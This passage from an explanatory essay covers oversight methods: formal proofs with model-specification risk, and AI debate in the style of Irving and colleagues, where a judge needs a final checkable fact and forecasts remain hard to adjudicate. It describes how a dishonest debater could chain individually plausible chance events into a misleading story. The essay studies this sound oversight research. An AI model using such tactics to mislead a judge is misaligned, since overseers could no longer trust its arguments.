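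Everything then depends on the model and the specification. Suppose the official has a proof that the yearly risk of a disaster is below one in a million, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has left out something serious, such as a flood that reaches both generators. If the risk would be 10% in that case, his overall risk is about

$$0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5\%,$$

or 5,000 times the figure in the proof. A model can allow for ignorance by covering a range of possibilities, but somebody has to choose the range. And while engineers have good models of generators, nobody has one that predicts whether a million people will want to live in the city they get.

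I think the approach is most useful for the parts of the plan that could do irreversible harm and that engineers understand well, such as the dam's control system. Random checks are close to useless there because they can't establish that the failure rate is low enough. A proof about valves and water levels also needs fewer assumptions than one about people.

### Where the argument ends

The prime-counting debate ends with the number 15, which the judge can divide by 3. Freivalds' test ends with two lists of numbers to compare. Irving and colleagues say that debate needs a final check of this kind. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

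A forecast is about an event that has not happened yet, so a judge cannot look up whether it is true. Suppose Alice forecasts that a dialysis clinic will open in year four, and Bob disputes it. Alice points to the signed contract. Bob says that six of the builder's last ten projects were late. Alice replies that those six were all on flood plains and this site is on a hill. The judge can check all of these facts now, and a debater who lied about any of them would lose. But Alice and Bob can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the clinic will open on time, and the judge has nothing further to check.

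Splitting the forecast into smaller events doesn't remove the difficulty, and it gives a dishonest debater a way to mislead. Irving and colleagues point out that when every step of a simulation involves chance, Alice could choose the chance outcomes so that each looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. If her story about a resident needs 20 independent events, each with an 80% chance, Bob can't call any one of them improbable, yet the whole story has about a 1% chance of coming true. He can ask her to state the probabilities and multiply them. The 2023 protocol does something like this systematically, with a person's judgement as the final authority on each probability.

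The judge could check a probability for a dice roll by rolling the dice a thousand times and counting. For the clinic, he has to decide whether 80% is about right from the contract, the six late projects and the hill. If Bob says 60%, the judge can choose the figure he finds more convincing or wait until year four.
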